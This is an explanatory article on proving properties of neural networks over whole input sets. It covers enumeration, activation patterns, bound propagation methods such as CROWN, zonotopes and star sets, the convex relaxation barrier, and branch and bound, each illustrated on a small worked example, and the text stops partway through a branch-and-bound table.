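# Guaranteeing neural network behaviour on every input without checking every input

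## What it means to guarantee behaviour on every input

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts its numerical weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Training and testing both use a finite number of inputs, but the finished network accepts any input of the right shape, and there are usually far more of those than anyone could run. The field of neural network verification tries to prove that the output has some property for all inputs in a stated set. Much of the demand comes from engineering applications where one bad output can be a disaster, such as advising aircraft how to avoid a collision.

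Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, traces proofs of program correctness to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program always stops and outputs the factorial of its input. Turing could state exactly what to prove because mathematics defines the factorial. Nobody can write down a comparable definition of "a picture of a dog", and Bollig (2026) remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* that if somebody could, there would probably be no need for the network. Researchers therefore mostly prove narrower properties that they can state exactly, rather than full correctness. For example, a slight change in brightness should not change the label of a photograph, and a robot with an obstacle on its right should not turn right.

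### The network and the claim

A feedforward network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b of constants (the biases), and applies an activation function g, giving g(Ax + b). Each component of the result is the output of one neuron. The most common activation function in verification research is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z). When a ReLU neuron's incoming sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

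Even tiny networks can be hard to understand. Bollig gives two with the same layout, two inputs and three ReLU neurons. One computes ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2), which simple algebra shows is exactly the larger of x1 and x2. The other has weights like 0.33 and 1.13, and the only easy way to study it is to run it. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), so it seems to compute roughly the maximum. But when x1 is zero and x2 grows, the output is 0.9972·x2 + 0.07, which is off by 2.7 at x2 = 1,000. Whether the network approximates the maximum to within 0.3 therefore depends on which inputs the claim covers.

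A guarantee therefore has to name its inputs. The standard form is

for every x in X, f(x) satisfies P.

Here f is the network, X is the input class (the set of inputs the guarantee is meant to cover) and P is the condition on the output. X and P form the specification. Albarghouthi calls them the precondition and the postcondition, terms from ordinary program verification. An input in X whose output violates P is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the claim.

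Most verifiers (programs that try to prove specifications) work on the negation of the property by searching for an x in X such that f(x) violates P. If no such x exists, the property holds. If the search finds one, the user gets a concrete failure to examine. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out both the property and its negation, and explains how they are related. The field's annual contest uses the same convention. In the rules that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a specification file describes a counterexample, and a tool proves the property by showing that none exists.

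One small network will serve as an example throughout. Its two inputs x1 and x2 each lie between −1 and 1, so the input class is a square, and it computes

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y = h1 + h2

The claim to prove is that y ≤ 2.5 on the whole square. The true maximum of y is 2, so the claim is true with 0.5 to spare.

### Strong and weak guarantees

The claim y ≤ 2.5 is a worst-case guarantee, since a single bad point would make it false. An average-case guarantee tolerates failures if they are rare or mild enough. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) expresses this kind of guarantee as a proof that the network's mean score, over inputs drawn from a distribution D, is at least b. On the example square, with all points equally likely, the mean of y is 2/3. A proof that the mean is at most 0.7 would be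 correct, but it would not show that y reaches 2 at some corners.

A probabilistic guarantee is also weaker because it usually rests on a random sample, so it has some chance of being wrong. For the example, it might be "with 99% confidence, y exceeds 1.9 on at most 3% of the square". (The true share is about 2.6%.) Such a guarantee can be useful, but it doesn't show where the bad inputs are, and it doesn't cover an adversary who picks inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from D.

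Guarantees also differ in how much of the input space they cover. Most published work proves local robustness, which means that the classification of one fixed input, such as a photograph, stays the same for every input within a distance ε of it. A global property has to hold over the whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a global version of robustness alongside the local one. In the global version, any two inputs in a large box that differ by at most ε in each coordinate must have outputs that differ by at most δ. Both inputs can vary, whereas the local definition fixes one of them, so a verifier has to reason about two copies of the network at once.

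The example network shows why local claims tend to be easier to prove. Within 0.1 of the point (0.5, 0) in each coordinate, both neurons stay on, so the network reduces to y = 2·x1 and y stays between 0.8 and 1.2. A verifier doesn't have to handle the kink in either ReLU. Over the full square, both neurons switch on and off, and a proof has to cover each combination. The global robustness statement is true for this network with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, because y changes by at most twice the larger of the two input changes, but showing this requires checking every piece of the function.

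A verification method is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. (*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines completeness as confirming every true property, which is nearly equivalent for a sound method that always finishes.) Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Many fast verifiers are sound but incomplete because they reason about an over-approximation, a set that contains every output the network can produce and usually some it cannot. As Fukuda and colleagues explain, such a verifier can raise a false alarm, a supposed counterexample that the real network handles correctly. Running the network on that input exposes the mistake but does not prove the property.

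The contest's scoring reflects how much worse unsoundness is than incompleteness. Ladner and colleagues give 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and minus 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample.

### What "exhaustive" can mean

People use "exhaustive" to mean running a network on every input, examining every activation pattern, or explaining every part of the network. Success at one of these does not necessarily help much with another.

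Running a network on every input (exhaustive enumeration) is sometimes feasible. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, put a rounding step in front of a collision-avoidance network so that its five inputs could take only 32, 41, 41, 4 and 4 values. That leaves 32 × 41 × 41 × 4 × 4 = 860,672 distinct inputs. Running a network with seven hidden layers of 100 neurons on all of them took 0.866 seconds, and one pass can settle any number of specifications of this form. The method is sound and complete. It can also run the same program that will be used in flight, which avoids the errors that many more sophisticated verifiers can introduce through their own arithmetic. However, the guarantee applies to the network together with its rounding step. A system that fed the same network unrounded sensor readings would compute a different function,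 and the check would prove very little about it.

The larger network processed about a million inputs per second. That rate gives a rough sense of scale for other cases, though speed would vary between networks.

| What one would enumerate | How many | Time at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded inputs of the collision-avoidance network | 860,672 | 0.9 seconds |
| Sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of 64 | 64^4 = 16,777,216 | 17 seconds |
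| Pairs of 32-bit numbers between −1 and 1 | about 4.5 × 10^18 | about 140,000 years |
| On/off combinations of 300 ReLUs | 2^300, about 2 × 10^90 | about 6 × 10^76 years |
| Colour images of 32 × 32 pixels | 256^3072, about 10^7398 | more than 10^7384 years |

The four-token case is the toy task that Gross and colleagues studied, in which each token is a whole number from 0 to 63 and the network has to output the largest of the four. The third row counts the points in the example square that a computer can store. That number is finite, but there are still too many points to check, even with only two inputs. The last row is for images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers with 256 possible levels each. Although these images are small, no hardware will ever be able to run the network on all of them.

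Examining every activation pattern replaces inputs by cases. An activation pattern records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. With the pattern fixed, every ReLU either copies its sum or outputs zero, so the whole network collapses into one linear function (plus a constant), and the inputs that share the pattern form a region with flat sides. The example network has four patterns:

- both neurons on: y = 2·x1
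- only h1 on: y = x1 + x2
- only h2 on: y = x1 − x2
- both off: y = 0

None of these expressions can exceed 2 when x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, so checking four cases proves the claim for all the infinitely many inputs in that range.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that a solver which naively splits on every neuron in a network with n ReLUs faces 2^n sub-problems in the worst case. The collision-avoidance networks they worked on had 300 ReLUs each.

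That figure counts every conceivable combination, but most of them correspond to no input. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with six hidden neurons and two inputs in which only seven of the 64 conceivable patterns occur. For larger networks, Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, argue that the number is typically roughly N^d / d!, where N is the number of neurons and d the number of inputs, whatever the depth. They prove an upper bound of this kind, up to a constant, for the average over networks with random weights. In experiments on networks learning to read handwritten digits, the count on two-dimensional slices of the input space started near N²/2 and changed little during training. With 300 neurons and five inputs, the formula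 gives about 20 billion patterns, which is still many but far fewer than 10^90.

This helps only for networks with few inputs. When a network has more inputs than neurons, Hanin and Rolnick's bound returns to 2^N, and image networks have thousands of inputs. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's patterns exactly is intractable under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer. Some algorithms list the regions one by one, but their running time grows with the number of regions.

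Another approach is to explain every part of the network. This is a project within mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer what trained weights compute. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) argues that it could lead to guarantees. To be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive, one would like to list all its features, meaning the properties of the input that it represents internally, such as "this text is in French". With a complete list, one could make claims about every feature, rather than about every input as in verification, and so might show that the network has no mechanism for some harmful behaviour. Such a list is hard to produce because of superposition, in which networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, so features overlap and do not line up with single neurons.

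In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) survey attempts to list a neural network's features. They conclude that researchers can now extract very large dictionaries of candidate features, but that these are not yet a reliable inventory. The explanations are also incomplete. In one study they review, deleting the unexplained part of a model's main internal signal severely disrupted the model, so a good deal of its behaviour evidently depended on that part.

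A more literal attempt to cover everything starts from the weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the parameters of a small language model (67 million parameters, four layers) into simple components that must add up to the original weights. Only a few components should matter on any given input. To test whether the others are idle, the procedure removes combinations of them, wholly or partly. It can't try every combination, so it searches for the most damaging ones, which is much the same compromise that testing makes with inputs. Even a perfect decomposition would not be a proof, because someone would still have to argue from what the components do to what the outputs can be for every x in X. A proof can also leave the network unexplained, as the four-case check above does when it proves y ≤ 2.5 without showing what the network is for.

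### Four corners instead of a continuum

Suppose someone runs the example network on a million random points of the square and never sees a value above 2. This is decent evidence but not proof, because it is easy to build a network that violates the claim and would probably pass the same test. Three more ReLUs with very large weights can add a spike of height 1 near x1 = 0.9, on a strip two billionths wide. The original y is at least 1.8 there, so the new output passes 2.5 and the claim is false. A million random points would miss the strip with a probability of about 99.9%. Although sampling can refute a claim over a continuum, confirming one also requires some fact about how the function behaves between the samples.

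For the original network such a fact is available. ReLU of a linear function is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex. This means that the value of y at a weighted average of some points is never more than the same weighted average of its values at those points. Every point of the square is a weighted average of the four corners. So y can nowhere exceed its largest corner value, and four runs settle the matter:

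| Corner (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is exactly 2, so y ≤ 2.5 holds everywhere. Adding more neurons to the hidden layer would generally add activation patterns, but it would not add corners. The argument does need convexity, which holds here because both weights into the output are positive. Positive output weights are sufficient for convexity but not necessary, since Bollig's maximum network has a negative one and the maximum is still convex. The network −ReLU(x1) − ReLU(−x1), which equals −|x1|, is not convex. It returns −1 at all four corners but 0 along the whole line x1 = 0, so checking only the corners would give a false upper bound of −1. Even with convexity, the finite set of corners can be too large to check, because it doubles with each input, reaching 32 for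 five inputs and 2^3072 for a small colour image.

Another way to exploit structure is to reason about a simpler function in place of the network. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to imitate the network. Order reduction derives a smaller model from the network itself, ideally with a bound on the difference between the two. Suppose a simpler function g stays within 0.3 of y on the whole square and never exceeds 2.2 there. Then y ≤ 2.5 on the square. This argument still requires a proof that g stays within 0.3 of y, which is again a claim about every x in X, now involving two functions. Albarghouthi states the strictest version, in which two classifiers must agree on every possible input, and considers it highly unlikely to hold in practice. Requiring agreement only near a chosen set of images is more realistic.

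Judging a method means asking how strong its claim is, how broad an input class it covers, how much computation it takes, and what it assumes. On this network, the corner check gives an exact worst-case bound over the entire input class in four runs, but it assumes the network is convex, which most trained networks are not. Jia and Rinard's method assumes nothing about the shape of the function and gives an exact answer in under a second, but it has to round the inputs and handles only five input variables.

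## Bounding the output over a whole set of inputs at once

Checking corners works only for convex functions. For other networks, verifiers usually push the whole input class through the network at once. The verifier starts with a simple description of the class, such as a box. After each layer, it computes a set guaranteed to contain everything the layer can produce. Albarghouthi describes this as executing the network on an infinite set. If every point in the last set satisfies the property, so does every output of the network.

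The exact set can have as many pieces as there are activation patterns, so finding it usually takes too much computation. The verifier instead computes an over-approximation with a simpler shape. This family of methods is called bound propagation. If the shape is loose, the verifier may fail to prove a true property.

### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which is a lower limit l and an upper limit u for every neuron. In a linear layer Wx + b, a neuron's sum is largest when every input with a positive weight sits at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight sits at its lower limit. Let W⁺ be the matrix W with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. The new limits are

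- lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it turns the range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the example network, x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie in [−2, 2]. After the ReLUs, h1 and h2 both lie in [0, 2]. Adding them gives 0 ≤ y ≤ 4, which is true but does not prove y ≤ 2.5.

All of the slack comes from the final addition. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only at the corner (1, 1), and h2 reaches 2 only at (1, −1), so their sum could reach 2 + 2 only if x2 were 1 and −1 at the same time. Each interval is exact for its own neuron, but the two intervals don't capture how the neurons depend on the same inputs.

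Computing interval bounds takes only a small multiple of the compute needed for an ordinary run of the network, but the overestimation compounds from layer to layer. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* describes the widths of the intervals as growing roughly geometrically with depth. For a deep network that wasn't trained with interval bounds in mind, the output bounds are often too wide to prove anything.

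### Linear bounds carried back to the input

A tighter method bounds each neuron by linear functions of its inputs instead of by two numbers. A ReLU that stays on, or stays off, over its whole range is already linear. Only a neuron with l < 0 < u, which the literature calls unstable, needs an approximation:

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the points (l, 0) and (u, u) on the graph of ReLU, and the graph never rises above the line between those points. The lower line is valid for every λ in that range, because λz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

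The verifier then works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. It collects terms, which leaves a linear function of the previous layer, and repeats until only the inputs remain. It can easily maximise the resulting linear function over a box by setting each input to whichever end of its range gives the larger value. CROWN, published in 2018, is the best-known algorithm of this kind.

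In the example both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Substituting it for both gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

This improves on 4 because linear bounds cancel the two x2 terms before maximizing over the inputs. Without the ReLUs, y would be (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, and linear bounds would give the exact range [−2, 2], whereas intervals would give [−4, 4].

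The bound of 3 still does not prove y ≤ 2.5. The remaining error comes from the gap between each ReLU and its upper line. Here that gap is 1 − |z|/2, which is 0 at both ends of the range and 1 in the middle. Along the edge x1 = 1, the two gaps add up to 1. At (1, 1), the first neuron's line is exact, but the second neuron has input 0 and its line is too high by 1. At (1, 0), both neurons have input 1, and each line is too high by 0.5. Linear bounds carry the dependence on x1 and x2 through the sum, but they still let every neuron be off by its full gap at the same point.

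The lower bound on y depends on the slope λ. With λ = 1/2 for both neurons, the substitution gives y ≥ x1, and so y ≥ −1. With λ = 0 it gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. In a deep network the best slopes are not obvious, so α-CROWN, a successor of CROWN, adjusts them by gradient steps, much as training adjusts weights. Every choice of slopes gives a true bound, so the search can stop at any time. Adjusting the slopes would not improve the upper bound of 3, however. Both neurons have positive output weights, so that calculation never uses the lower lines.

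Most of the computation goes into finding l and u for each hidden neuron, which the verifier needs to draw the lines. Good limits require a separate backward pass for every neuron. When the input class is smaller, fewer neurons are unstable and the bounds are tighter. Both neurons in the example stay on for inputs within 0.1 of (0.5, 0), so linear bounds give the exact range [0.8, 1.2], while intervals give [0.6, 1.4].

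### Zonotopes and star sets

A verifier can also pass a geometric shape forwards through the network. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as the set of all points c + Gε, where c is a centre, G is a matrix and every entry of ε ranges freely over [−1, 1]. Each column of G is a direction in which the point may move. Two neurons that share an entry of ε move together, which is how a zonotope represents dependence. A linear layer with weights W and bias b maps the zonotope exactly to another zonotope, with centre Wc + b and matrix WG.

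At an unstable ReLU, the standard rule encloses the graph between two parallel lines. In the example these are z/2 and z/2 + 1, so h1 = (x1 + x2)/2 + 1/2 + ε3/2, where ε3 is a new entry standing for the unknown position between the lines. The second neuron gets its own entry, ε4, and the sum is y = x1 + 1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2. The smallest value of a linear function over a zonotope is its value at the centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, a formula that *From Points to Sets* (2026) gives in general form. The smallest value of y is therefore 1 − (1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = −1, and the largest is 3. The true output is never negative, so the zonotope's lower bound is looser than the one from plain intervals, but its upper bound is tighter. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, trace the difference between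 zonotope methods and CROWN to the fact that a zonotope forces the lower line to have the same slope as the upper one.

Star sets drop the requirement that each entry vary independently. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as all points c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm whose coefficients satisfy a list of linear inequalities, Pα ≤ q. A linear layer changes c and the vectors v but leaves the inequalities alone. At an unstable ReLU, the exact method splits the star into one with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. The approximate method keeps a single star and adds a new coefficient for the output h with three inequalities, h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which together describe a triangle. Finding a neuron's limits then means solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

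Constrained zonotopes are nearly the same object under another name. They add linear constraints on ε to an ordinary zonotope, and according to *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026), they can represent any convex shape with flat sides. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), too, each unstable ReLU adds more constraints.

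| Set description | Main cost | Range of y in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | One pass through the network | [0, 4] |
| Zonotope | Matrix products that grow with every unstable ReLU | [−1, 3] |
| Linear bounds, slopes optimised | A backward pass for each neuron, repeated as the slopes change | [0, 3] |
| Star set, approximate | A linear program for each limit | [0, 3] |
| Star set, exact | Up to twice as many sets after each unstable ReLU | [0, 2] |

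Only the exact star set proves y ≤ 2.5, by treating each activation pattern as a separate case. All these shapes are still in use. Among the 2026 contest entries that Ladner and colleagues describe, CORA and PyRAT use zonotopes, NNV and nnenum use star sets, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bounds.

### Smooth activations and attention

This approach does not depend on ReLU. For a smooth activation such as tanh, *From Points to Sets* takes the slope of the straight line between the function's values at the two ends of the range and computes how far the function deviates from that line. On [−1, 1] the slope is 0.762, and tanh(z) stays within 0.082 of 0.762z. The approximation gets worse as the range widens. The rest of the procedure is the same as for ReLU.

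Softmax is harder to bound. It turns scores s1, …, sn into positive weights that add up to 1 by the formula exp(si)/(exp(s1) + … + exp(sn)). Suppose there are two scores, each in [−1, 1]. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives an upper limit of about 3.7 for the first weight, even though it can never exceed 1. The limit is too high because s1 appears in both, and separate bounds allow it a different value in each. Rewriting the first weight as 1/(1 + exp(s2 − s1)) gives the correct range of 0.12 to 0.88. The second weight has the same range, so a box, which bounds each weight separately, still allows the two to sum to 1.76.

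Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use softmax in every attention layer. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores a pair of tokens by multiplying one token's query by the other's key, component by component, and summing the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights, which the layer uses to average the value vectors. Both factors in each product vary with the input, so the score is not linear in the input even before softmax.

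Linear functions can bound a product. If q and k both lie in [−1, 1], then (q + 1)(k + 1) ≥ 0, so qk ≥ −q − k − 1. Similarly, (1 − q)(1 − k) ≥ 0 gives qk ≥ q + k − 1. Both bounds equal −1 at q = k = 0, where the true product is 0, and these gaps can add up because an attention score sums many such products. *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, by Huang, Wei and colleagues, proposes two kinds of linear bound for these inner products, with parameters that the verifier can tune, as α-CROWN tunes slopes.

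Richer shapes can follow the curvature more closely. Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025), in *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, argue that plain zonotopes are too coarse for softmax and use zonotopes with additional on/off variables, which can describe non-convex sets. Bounding such a set normally requires integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers), whose running time can grow exponentially. They replace that step with a faster optimisation based on Lagrangian duality, which penalises violations of each constraint.

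### The convex relaxation barrier

Linear bounds, zonotopes and approximate star sets all lose accuracy at unstable neurons. Choosing better lines can help, but in 2019 Salman and colleagues showed that the improvement has a limit. The triangle from the star-set rule is the smallest convex set containing the graph of ReLU on [l, u], so a verifier that uses the triangle at every neuron and solves the resulting linear programs exactly gets the best bound available to any method that relaxes (loosely approximates) neurons one at a time. They also proved that a family of methods based on Lagrangian duality, which looked as though it might do better, has the same limit. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

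In the example, the barrier is 3. At the input (1, 0), both neurons receive z = 1, and the triangle allows any h between 1 and 1.5. Setting h1 = h2 = 1.5 satisfies every constraint and gives y = 3, so no method of this kind can prove y ≤ 2.5 without splitting into cases.

To find out whether the barrier matters in practice, Salman and colleagues computed it for small image classifiers, using more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and had been trained partly on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause errors. They asked what share of handwritten digits this network could get wrong if every pixel could change by up to 0.1. An exact solver, given an hour for each image, placed the answer between 16.25% and 34.37%. A fast relaxation could guarantee only that it was at most 71.34%. The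 best possible neuron-by-neuron relaxation lowered that bound to 61.59%, which removed about 10 of the at least 36 percentage points by which the fast relaxation had overestimated the answer.

The relaxations came closer to the true figure on networks trained with a method from earlier research that rewards tight relaxations. On one such network the true figure was 14.45% and the best relaxation gave 17.24%. The barrier limits what a verifier can prove about a given network, but one can still choose a network on which that limit is close to the true figure.

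### Using more than one neuron's range

In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) got past the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. The triangle relaxation treats ReLU as a function of a single number z and ignores how z depends on the neuron's inputs. They instead treated the neuron as a function of all its inputs, each with its own range, and derived the tightest convex set containing that function's graph.

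In the example, x1 ≤ 1, so x1 + x2 is at most 1 + x2. Since x2 ≥ −1, zero is also at most 1 + x2. Therefore ReLU(x1 + x2) ≤ 1 + x2, and the same reasoning gives ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum and proves the claim.

A neuron with many inputs can need exponentially many inequalities of this type. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of inputs can find the most useful inequality at a given point, so a verifier can add them as needed. A fast version of their method certified more images than the best method that stays within the barrier. The example makes the technique look somewhat better than it generally is, because the neurons' inputs there fill the whole box. In deeper layers the box is itself an over-approximation, which makes the new inequalities looser.

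Another way past the barrier is to constrain several neurons jointly. The pair z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 fills only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2 inside the square [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. Since h1 ≤ |z1| and h2 ≤ |z2|, we get h1 + h2 ≤ 2. Finding joint constraints like this for every group of neurons in a large network takes a lot of computation, so *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) computes them only for a few neurons chosen by a heuristic and uses ordinary single-neuron bounds for the rest.

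Cutting planes come from integer programming. Each neuron has a variable s that is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off. In the example, h1 ≤ 2·s1 and h2 ≤ 2·s2. If a verifier makes the problem easier by allowing fractional values of s, the constraints reduce to the triangle and the bound is 3 again. A cutting plane, or cut, is an additional inequality that removes fractional solutions without removing any genuine one. When both neurons are on, y = 2·x1 ≤ 2, so no counterexample to y ≤ 2.5 can have both on. The verifier can therefore add s1 + s2 ≤ 1 to its search for a counterexample. Then y ≤ 2·s1 + 2·s2 ≤ 2, so no counterexample exists.

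Earlier verifiers got their cuts from a general integer-programming solver, so their results depended on whether that solver found useful ones. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) derives cuts from cases that the verifier has already settled while splitting the problem (branch and bound), as in the example above. The verifier then uses the cuts directly in bound propagation on a graphics processor (GPU), without a linear-programming solver. α,β-CROWN now uses cuts from both sources.

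### How large a network

The networks in the 2026 contest range from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest is VGG16, an image classifier with 150,528 input values, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers with full-image perturbations have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and their designers replaced the usual normalisation step with one that is easier to verify. Difficulty therefore depends less on the number of parameters than on the number of unstable neurons, the depth and the types of operation.

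One entry, SuperSimple, uses bounds alone. It runs CROWN and α-CROWN and never splits a problem into cases. It proved 544 properties in the main track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, which does split. The 544 figure probably understates how often bounds are enough, because several benchmarks had excluded properties that basic CROWN could prove.

Bound propagation normally keeps all its matrices on one GPU, so memory is a practical limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* adapts two techniques from the training of large models to spread these matrices over two GPUs. One of them, tensor parallelism, divides the calculation itself. On a network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, which has over a billion weights, it cut peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. In deeper networks it had to use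 intervals instead for some hidden neurons, and on one six-layer network with 256 neurons per layer the output limits changed by more than 700.

Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights across GPUs and reassembles each weight matrix just before use. It reproduced the single-GPU bounds exactly and lowered peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks. But it saved no memory once the verifier began splitting the problem into cases, because the adjustable slopes then took up most of the memory. For a network with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the slopes occupied about 1.5 gigabytes. More GPUs would help only if the slopes could also be divided among them.

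Researchers can now bound single layers of a language model, but not yet a whole model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses attention layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, using polynomial zonotopes, which allow products of the ε entries and so can represent the multiplication of queries and keys. Writing out each score in full would take about 590,000 terms, so the method computes the limits directly from the formula for the score, in about one second per sample. CROWN did better than intervals on the smaller models in the study but worse on GPT-2, so the usual ranking of methods may not hold for large attention layers.

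Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, also verify GPT-2 one layer at a time, because current verifiers can't carry a set of input sentences with synonym substitutions through every layer. At each layer, they build a new set, the smallest convex set around the internal values that the altered sentences produce there. A proof about layer 6 then holds for everything in that layer's set, but there is no proof that the set contains every value the original input class could produce there.

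## Splitting the input set into cases until the answer is exact

When bounds over the whole input class are too loose to settle a claim, a verifier can split the class into cases and bound each one separately. The bounds usually get tighter as the cases get narrower. Once a case fixes every ReLU as on or off, the network is linear there, and a linear program gives the exact answer. A verifier that keeps splitting therefore eventually reaches either a proof or a counterexample, which makes it complete. The number of cases can grow very quickly, so most research on complete verification tries to keep it small.

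### Reluplex and integer programming

Katz and colleagues built Reluplex in 2017 to check aircraft collision-avoidance networks. It adapts simplex, the standard algorithm for linear programs, which keeps a trial value for every variable and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Simplex can't handle a ReLU directly because a ReLU isn't linear. Reluplex gives each neuron two variables, z for its incoming sum and h for its output. It allows their values to violate h = ReLU(z) at first and repairs the violation later by changing one of them.

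Suppose Reluplex searches the example square for a point where y is at least 2.5. It might start at x1 = x2 = 0 with h1 = 2 and h2 = 0.5. These outputs add up to 2.5, but z1 is 0, so h1 should be 0. Moving to (1, 1) raises z1 to 2 and repairs the first neuron, but h2 is still wrong because z2 is still 0. Lowering x2 to 0.5 repairs the second neuron but breaks the first, because z1 drops to 1.5. No sequence of repairs can succeed, since the true output never exceeds 2.

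After repairing the same neuron a set number of times, Reluplex splits the problem into one case with the neuron on and one with it off. In each case the neuron's constraint is linear, so simplex can handle it. Reluplex only splits on neurons that reach this repair limit, so it usually needs far fewer cases than the worst case of 2^n for n neurons.

The original checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools in the 2026 competition answered all 186 questions about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. Some questions are still difficult. One took the winning tool 12.9 seconds, and eight of the 13 tools couldn't answer it.

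Another early approach was to hand the whole problem to an integer-programming solver. For each unstable neuron with limits l < 0 < u, the encoding adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·s
- h ≤ z − l(1 − s)

If s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force h = z. If s = 0, the first and third force h = 0. The solver first lets s take fractional values, which in the example gives the loose bound of 3 again, for instance when both s variables are 0.75. Since 0.75 is not allowed, the solver then sets s1 to 0 and to 1, and solves each version separately.

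Good limits l and u tighten the inequalities and make the problem smaller, since neurons that stay on or stay off need no s variable. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake showed in 2019 that computing good limits first can greatly speed up the solver. α,β-CROWN still uses this encoding for smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN.

### Branch and bound

In 2018 Rudy Bunel and colleagues pointed out that both approaches are forms of branch and bound. Most complete verifiers now use a version built on bound propagation. It keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the whole input class, and repeats these steps:

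1. Take a case from the list and bound the output over it.
2. If the bound proves the claim for that case, discard the case.
3. Otherwise, search the case for a counterexample. If the search finds one, the claim is false.
4. If it finds none, choose a neuron or an input and split the case in two.
5. Add the new constraint to each half and put both halves on the list.

When the list is empty, the claim is proved.

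*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in terms of the margin by which the bound satisfies the claim. For y ≤ 2.5, the first margin in the example is 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. A positive margin proves the claim for that case, while a negative margin usually means only that the bound is too loose. But if every neuron is fixed, the bound can be made exact, and a negative margin then means the claim is false.

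The example takes two splits:

| Case | Bound on y | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 3 | Split on the first neuron |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | 2 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 3 | Split on the second neuron |
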